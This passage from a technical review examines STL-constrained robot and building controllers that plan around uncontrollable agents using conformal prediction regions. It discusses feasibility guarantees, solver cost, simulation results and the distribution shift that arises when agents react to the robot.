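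They also report that their regions were tighter, since 973 of 1,000 test trajectories stayed inside them, compared with 984 for the old regions. But a joint score should cover about 900. With 610 calibration trajectories, 973 is nearly five standard deviations above that, so the test trajectories were probably easier to predict than the calibration ones.

The first version of the STL paper had simply assumed that the program would have a solution at every step. In the published version, Yu and colleagues adopt gradual relaxation and apply it to each predicate:

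$$-\max_{0\le s\le k}\;\min_{y\in B_{\tau|s}}\mu(x_\tau,y)\;\le\;M\,(1-z^\mu_\tau)-\epsilon.$$

The maximum runs over all steps $s$ at which the predictor has made a forecast so far. A predicate can therefore count as true if it holds throughout at least one of the regions issued for step τ, and that region can differ between predicates.

To see that a plan remains valid, take a plan that solves the program at step $k$. The robot applies its first control and then observes the agents at step $k+1$. Suppose they are inside all the regions issued for that step. The rest of the old plan then solves the new program:

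- For steps up to $k$, the controller has the same observations as before, so the predicates keep their values.
- At step $k+1$, each predicate that the plan relied on held for every position in some region. The observed position is in that region, so the predicate is true.
- For later steps, the old regions are still available, so every predicate that could count as true before still can.

The same argument applies at each step, so if the agents stay inside all their regions for the whole run, the program always has a solution and the observed trajectory satisfies the formula.

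Unlike the planner of Stamouli and colleagues, the STL controller cannot guarantee a solution with certainty, because whether a formula holds also depends on past steps. If an agent leaves its region at step $k+1$ and this makes a predicate false that the plan needed to be true, no later control can change that. Another plan, such as one with a later arrival time, may exist but is not guaranteed to.

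Theorem 6 states the result. Suppose the program with the relaxed constraints has a solution at step 0. Then it has a solution at every step from 1 to T − 1 with probability at least 1 − δ, and applying the first control of each new solution fulfils the task with probability at least 1 − δ. The premise matters, because the theorem gives no guarantee for a task that is infeasible at the start. (The next section discusses what it does to the probability.)

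The proof also suggests that if the solver runs out of time at some step, the robot can follow the rest of its previous plan without losing the guarantee.

### What the optimization costs

Mixed integer programs are NP-hard in general, and the worst-case solution time of all known methods grows exponentially with problem size. The encoding of Raman and colleagues keeps all constraints linear when the robot's dynamics and the predicates are linear. But the KKT conditions add products of unknowns, such as λ times the squared distance, which make the constraints nonconvex.

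Gradual relaxation multiplies the number of nonconvex constraints by about $k+1$ at step $k$, according to Yu and colleagues. Each future step then has $k+1$ regions, and each region has its own KKT conditions and a binary variable that indicates whether the predicate holds there. Fewer steps remain as $k$ grows, so the program is largest halfway through the task. With $T = 20$, each predicate that applies at every step needs 20 sets of KKT conditions at step 0, 110 at step 10 and 20 again at step 19.

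Bahari Kordabad and colleagues tested SCIP on nonlinear programs of this general type. Each robot had to visit a charging station and then a goal within 20 steps, while avoiding an obstacle and the other robots. They limited each run to 10,000 seconds. SCIP found a plan in all ten runs with three or four robots, in three of ten with six, and in one of ten with eight.

Their own method lists the implicants, ranks them using a rough solution, and solves an ordinary nonlinear program for one implicant at a time. It took about 135 seconds for eight robots, while SCIP's one successful run took 5,046 seconds. The comparison only partly applies here, because all the robots were controllable and the difficulty came from their dynamics rather than from KKT conditions. But an implicant is just a list of predicates and times, so one could probably impose the worst-case constraints on it too.

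## Simulation results and the limits of the guarantee

Yu and colleagues tested their controllers in the same two simulations used for the prediction regions, heating a hall and following a robot, again with δ = 0.15. Both used an LSTM to make predictions, a recurrent neural network like the one in the earlier pedestrian tests. Neither simulation involves pedestrians or recordings of real agents.

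### The two tasks

In the first study, the controller sets the heater valve of a public hall, while people in two meeting rooms adjust their own temperatures. The hall must stay within 5°C of both rooms for an hour, so that people who move between them feel comfortable, and the hour must begin within the first four minutes. With one step every two minutes, the task is

$$F_{[0,\,2]}\,G_{[0,\,30]}\big(|x-Y_2|\le 5\;\wedge\;|x-Y_3|\le 5\big),$$

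where $x$ is the temperature of the hall and $Y_2$ and $Y_3$ are those of the rooms. The task horizon is 32 steps.

The hall starts at 5°C, the outside temperature. With the valve fully open, it reaches 13°C in the model after one step and 18.8°C after two. If the rooms are warmer than 18°C, the hour can therefore begin only at the last permitted step. The predictor receives six earlier readings from the rooms, so the first forecast differs from run to run.

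In the second study, a robot follows an uncontrollable agent, also a robot, through a 10-by-10-metre workspace with three obstacles. Each step lasts one second, and T = 20. The leader must visit one region from step 4 to step 6, another from step 9 to step 13, and a third near the end. Random disturbances shift it by up to 15 centimetres per step in each coordinate. The follower must avoid the obstacles and stay within 2 metres of the leader in each coordinate. It must also spend three consecutive steps in a region next to the leader's last region, starting at some step from 16 to 18. The leader has its own controller for its part of the task, so the results below concern only the follower's part.

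The distance limit is the only condition in the follower's task that involves the leader, so with the misprinted minimum in that limit, the follower could ignore the leader.

### What the controllers achieved

Yu and her co-authors ran each controller on all 1,000 test trajectories. They calculated the satisfaction rate only over runs in which the optimization problem had a solution at step 0. The times are averages for a whole run.

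| Study and encoding | Control | Feasible at start | Stayed feasible | Satisfaction rate | Average robustness | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rooms, yes-or-no | Open-loop | 1,000 | – | 0.955 | 0.15 | 0.148 s |
| Rooms, yes-or-no | Closed-loop | 999 | 986 | 0.987 | 0.07 | 5.90 s |
| Rooms, robustness | Open-loop | 927 | – | 1.0 | 2.92 | 1.79 s |
| Rooms, robustness | Closed-loop | 923 | 890 | 0.964 | 2.80 | 147.29 s |
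| Robot, yes-or-no | Open-loop | 1,000 | – | 1.0 | 0.06490 | 0.70 s |
| Robot, yes-or-no | Closed-loop | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.0 | 0.06489 | 14.80 s |

All the satisfaction rates are well above 0.85. In the room study with the yes-or-no encoding, the optimizer minimized heater use, which left an average margin of only 0.15°C. The closed-loop controller failed less often than the open-loop one because it could respond to new readings. When the optimizer maximized robustness instead, the margin rose to almost 3°C, and none of the open-loop runs failed.

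In the closed-loop rows, the satisfaction rate equals the share of runs that stayed feasible (986/999 = 0.987 and 890/923 = 0.964). This would happen if every run that stayed feasible succeeded and every other run failed or was counted as a failure. A controller that fell back on its last valid plan might have saved some of the runs that became infeasible.

With the robustness encoding, replanning lowered the satisfaction rate from 1.0 to 0.964. Yu and her co-authors attribute this to the nonconvexity of the problem and the performance of the solver. This is plausible, but under Theorem 6 the problem can also become infeasible when an agent leaves one of its prediction regions, which the coverage tests suggest happens in about 13 percent of runs. Checking the 33 runs that became infeasible could separate the two causes. In any of these runs where the rooms stayed inside all their regions,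 a solution existed and the solver failed to find it.

The reason for the drop from 1,000 feasible starts to 927 in the open-loop runs is also unclear. The paper gives the required robustness both as larger than 1 and as at least 0. A threshold of 1 would exclude plans with small margins, which could explain the drop. With a threshold of 0, both encodings should accept essentially the same tasks, so the solver would have failed to find existing solutions for the other 73 starts.

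The robot study is a weaker test of the prediction regions than its perfect score suggests. According to the coverage tests, the leader leaves at least one open-loop region in roughly 15 percent of runs, yet the follower never failed. The two controllers also had almost the same average robustness, about 6.5 centimetres, which suggests that an obstacle or the edge of the final region, rather than the distance to the leader, usually set the smallest margin.

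Computing time matters more for the robot than for the hall. The slowest room controller needed about 4.6 seconds per step on average, out of the two minutes available. The closed-loop robot controller needed 0.74 seconds of its one-second step. The program is largest halfway through the task, so some steps may take longer than a second, but the authors report only total times.

### Failure among runs that start

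The probability 1 − δ is an average over all runs, including those in which the program has no solution at step 0. But an operator may care more about how often the robot fails once it has found a plan and set off, and that rate can be higher than δ.

After a feasible start, the task can fail only if an agent leaves one of its regions, which happens in at most a share δ of all runs. In the worst case, all of these runs are feasible at the start. If $f$ is the share of runs with a feasible start, then

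$$\mathrm{Prob}(\text{failure}\mid\text{feasible at the start})\;\le\;\frac{\delta}{f}.$$

For the closed-loop room controller with the robustness encoding, $f$ is about 0.923, so the bound is 0.15/0.923 ≈ 0.163. The satisfaction rate of 0.964 should therefore be compared with 0.837 rather than 0.85, which makes little difference here.

It would matter for a task that is rarely feasible. Suppose a robot may cross a busy corridor only when the forecast shows a wide gap between pedestrians, which happens in 30 percent of runs. The bound is then 0.15/0.3 = 0.5. If the predictor sometimes forecasts gaps that never open, the robot sets off in all of those runs, so bad forecasts are more common among its attempts than among all runs.

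### Agents that react to the robot

The guarantee's main assumption is that the agents' behaviour does not depend on the robot. The simulations could not test this assumption because the controllers ran against trajectories that the researchers had generated in advance.

Real pedestrians may stop, speed up or step aside when a vehicle approaches. If an engineer collects calibration data near a slow car and uses them to plan for a faster one, the data no longer represent how pedestrians will behave around the car. New recordings alone do not fix this interaction-driven distribution shift, because they change the prediction regions, which changes the car's plan, which changes the pedestrians' behaviour again.

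Yu and her co-authors defend the assumption by saying that a self-driving car that acts cautiously changes pedestrians' behaviour only minimally. They do not estimate how much a small reaction would reduce coverage. A timed task also limits how cautious a robot can be, because the robot may have to enter a crowd to meet a deadline.

They add that robust or adaptive conformal prediction could relax the assumption. Robust versions enlarge the regions to cover every distribution within a chosen distance of the calibration data, so the engineer has to know how large the shift can be. Adaptive versions adjust the regions as errors occur, but they typically guarantee coverage only on average over a long period, while an STL task needs all the regions to hold in one particular run.

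One alternative is to record the robot and the agent together. In *SPARC*, Wang, Li and Yin (2024) assume that a pedestrian's next movement depends on the vehicle's current state, and that this dependence stays the same over time. A neural network predicts the movement from both their histories, and conformal prediction puts a region around the forecast. The controller then allows only controls that keep a control barrier function, which is nonnegative in safe states, from falling below zero. The stated guarantee is that the vehicle is safe after each control period, here 0.1 seconds, with at least the chosen probability.

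In simulations of a pedestrian crossing, the car encountered a pedestrian in 11.2 percent of runs. With an accepted failure probability of 0.15, 14.46 percent of these encounters ended in a collision. The collision rate was 96.43 percent for a controller that used the forecasts without regions.

The test does not quite support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that their guarantee holds in practice. The regions extended 0.75 metres in one direction and 2.86 metres in the other, and the random part of the pedestrian's movement had standard deviations of 0.5 and 2 metres in those directions. About 85 percent of normally distributed errors lie within 1.44 standard deviations, which here is 0.72 and 2.88 metres. The regions therefore seem to cover about 85 percent of movements in one direction during a single period, which does not imply an 85 percent chance of staying safe over a run of 100 periods.

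The joint data also do not remove the distribution shift entirely, because the new controller may take the vehicle into states that were rare in the recordings, where the predictor may be less accurate. SPARC only keeps the system inside a safe set, so it does not handle full STL tasks.

*A Stackelberg game approach for signal temporal logic motion planning* (Cui, Yu and colleagues, 2026) handles full STL tasks for both the robot and the agent. It replaces the statistics with a model of the agent's goal. The robot commits to a sequence of controls and announces it. The agent, whose STL task the robot knows, then chooses any response that fulfils that task. The robot's plan must succeed against all such responses.

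To find a plan, the optimizer starts with a few random agent responses and solves the problem for those. It then searches for a response that fulfils the agent's task but makes the robot's task fail, adds it to the list and solves again. When no such response exists, the plan is valid. The robot can also choose a plan that makes the agent's task impossible. The method then assumes that the agent stops interfering or follows another fallback policy that the robot knows.

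In one test, the robot and the agent pushed the same vehicle, with the agent's push limited to 0.01 and the robot's to 3. The cost was essentially the negative of the robot's robustness, so lower was better. A plan that let the agent succeed had a cost of −0.36, one that made the agent's task impossible had −1.0, and a baseline that treated the agent as an enemy had about 0. Cui and colleagues take this as evidence that treating the agent as an enemy is too conservative.

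But the baseline was probably far from the best such plan. Over the 12.5-second task, the agent's push can move the vehicle by at most 0.78 units in each coordinate. The plan with robustness 1.0 should therefore keep a margin of at least 0.2 even against a hostile agent.

In a second test, two other robots had to stay close to the one controlled robot, and the optimizer found a plan in under a second. The method is still open-loop, and its computing time grows exponentially with the number of agents. It is better suited to robots that share their missions than to pedestrians, who rarely tell a vehicle where they are going or consider its plan before choosing a path.

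### Recalibrating as the plan changes

Other researchers keep conformal prediction and address the distribution shift directly. Kuipers, Tumu and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, study how to use data collected under an old policy to predict what several agents will do under a new one. Their work does not include a controller.

Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, repeat the whole cycle, adapting the controller each time to the agents' new behaviour. They model how the agents' distribution responds to the controller and give conditions under which the cycle converges. In simulations with two and three agents, their method's success rate was up to 9.6 percent higher than those of other methods based on conformal prediction. The simulations tested collision avoidance, not full STL tasks.

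Lindemann's own answer, published with three co-authors in June 2026, is *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman et al., 2026). Its open-loop planner is designed to keep every episode safe, not only the final one. In episode $j$, it computes a plan $\pi_j$ that is safe for all agent trajectories within a radius $r_j$ of a fixed forecast. The robot executes this plan many times and records the agents' trajectories. Conformal prediction then uses these recordings to compute a radius $q_j$ that is valid for that plan.

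The next plan will change the agents' behaviour, so its radius needs an extra margin:

$$r_{j+1}\;\ge\;q_j+\beta\,\|\pi_{j+1}-\pi_j\|.$$

The last factor is the largest change in the controls at any step, and β limits how far the agents can move in response to each unit of change. The planner can search for the smallest radius that satisfies this condition by solving the planning problem again for each candidate radius.

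There is also a formula, if the plan changes gradually with the radius. Let κ be the largest shift in the agents' positions, in metres, that a one-metre change of radius can cause. If $q_j \le r_j$ and κ < 1, the new radius is

$$r_{j+1}=\frac{q_j+\kappa r_j}{1+\kappa}.$$

With an old radius of 2 metres, $q_j$ = 0.8 and κ = 0.5, the new radius is 1.2 metres. The radius changes by 0.8 metres, so the agents can shift by at most 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 metres, and adding this to $q_j$ gives the new radius of 1.2 metres.

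Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues tested this on a car and a simulated pedestrian who moves away from it, using a predictor that deliberately ignored this reaction. They accepted a failure probability of 0.1 and recorded 1,000 runs per episode. The radius settled at about 0.78, and coverage stayed at or above the target. When they recalibrated without the extra margin, coverage fell almost to zero in the early episodes and recovered only once the radius had settled. With a single calibration at the start, it also collapsed. (Low coverage here does not necessarily mean collisions, because a pedestrian can leave the region by stepping away from the car.)

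In the second test, a quadcopter flew among five others, and the radius shrank from 8 metres to about 1 metre. This test is weaker evidence about safety because none of the methods led to a collision. The other quadcopters had learned to avoid collisions and hardly changed their behaviour in response to the new plans. The test used κ = 0.6, but the convergence theorem requires κ < 1/3, so the theorem does not explain why the radius settled.

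They also calibrated each quadcopter separately and used the largest of the five radii. If each quadcopter may leave its region with probability 0.1, the probability that at least one leaves could be as high as 0.5. The joint score from the STL method would avoid this problem. Coverage still stayed above 90 percent, probably because a correction for the small calibration set of 200 runs raised each quadcopter's level to about 98.7 percent.

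The per-episode guarantee requires a safe first radius and a valid β. An engineer can estimate β from data, but the theorem needs a true upper bound, and the bound in the paper grows quickly with the length of the task. The robot must also be able to repeat the same plan hundreds of times in the same situation, which might be possible for a delivery robot on a fixed route but not for a car at an unfamiliar intersection.

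The safety condition in this framework can be any function of the complete trajectories, so in principle it could be the negative of an STL formula's robustness, but Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues give no STL encoding and test no STL task. The formula for the radius would also be hard to reuse, because in an STL task a slightly larger radius can make the optimizer choose a different arrival time or pass a pedestrian on the other side. The controls then change abruptly, and the extra margin may become so large that no plan satisfies it.
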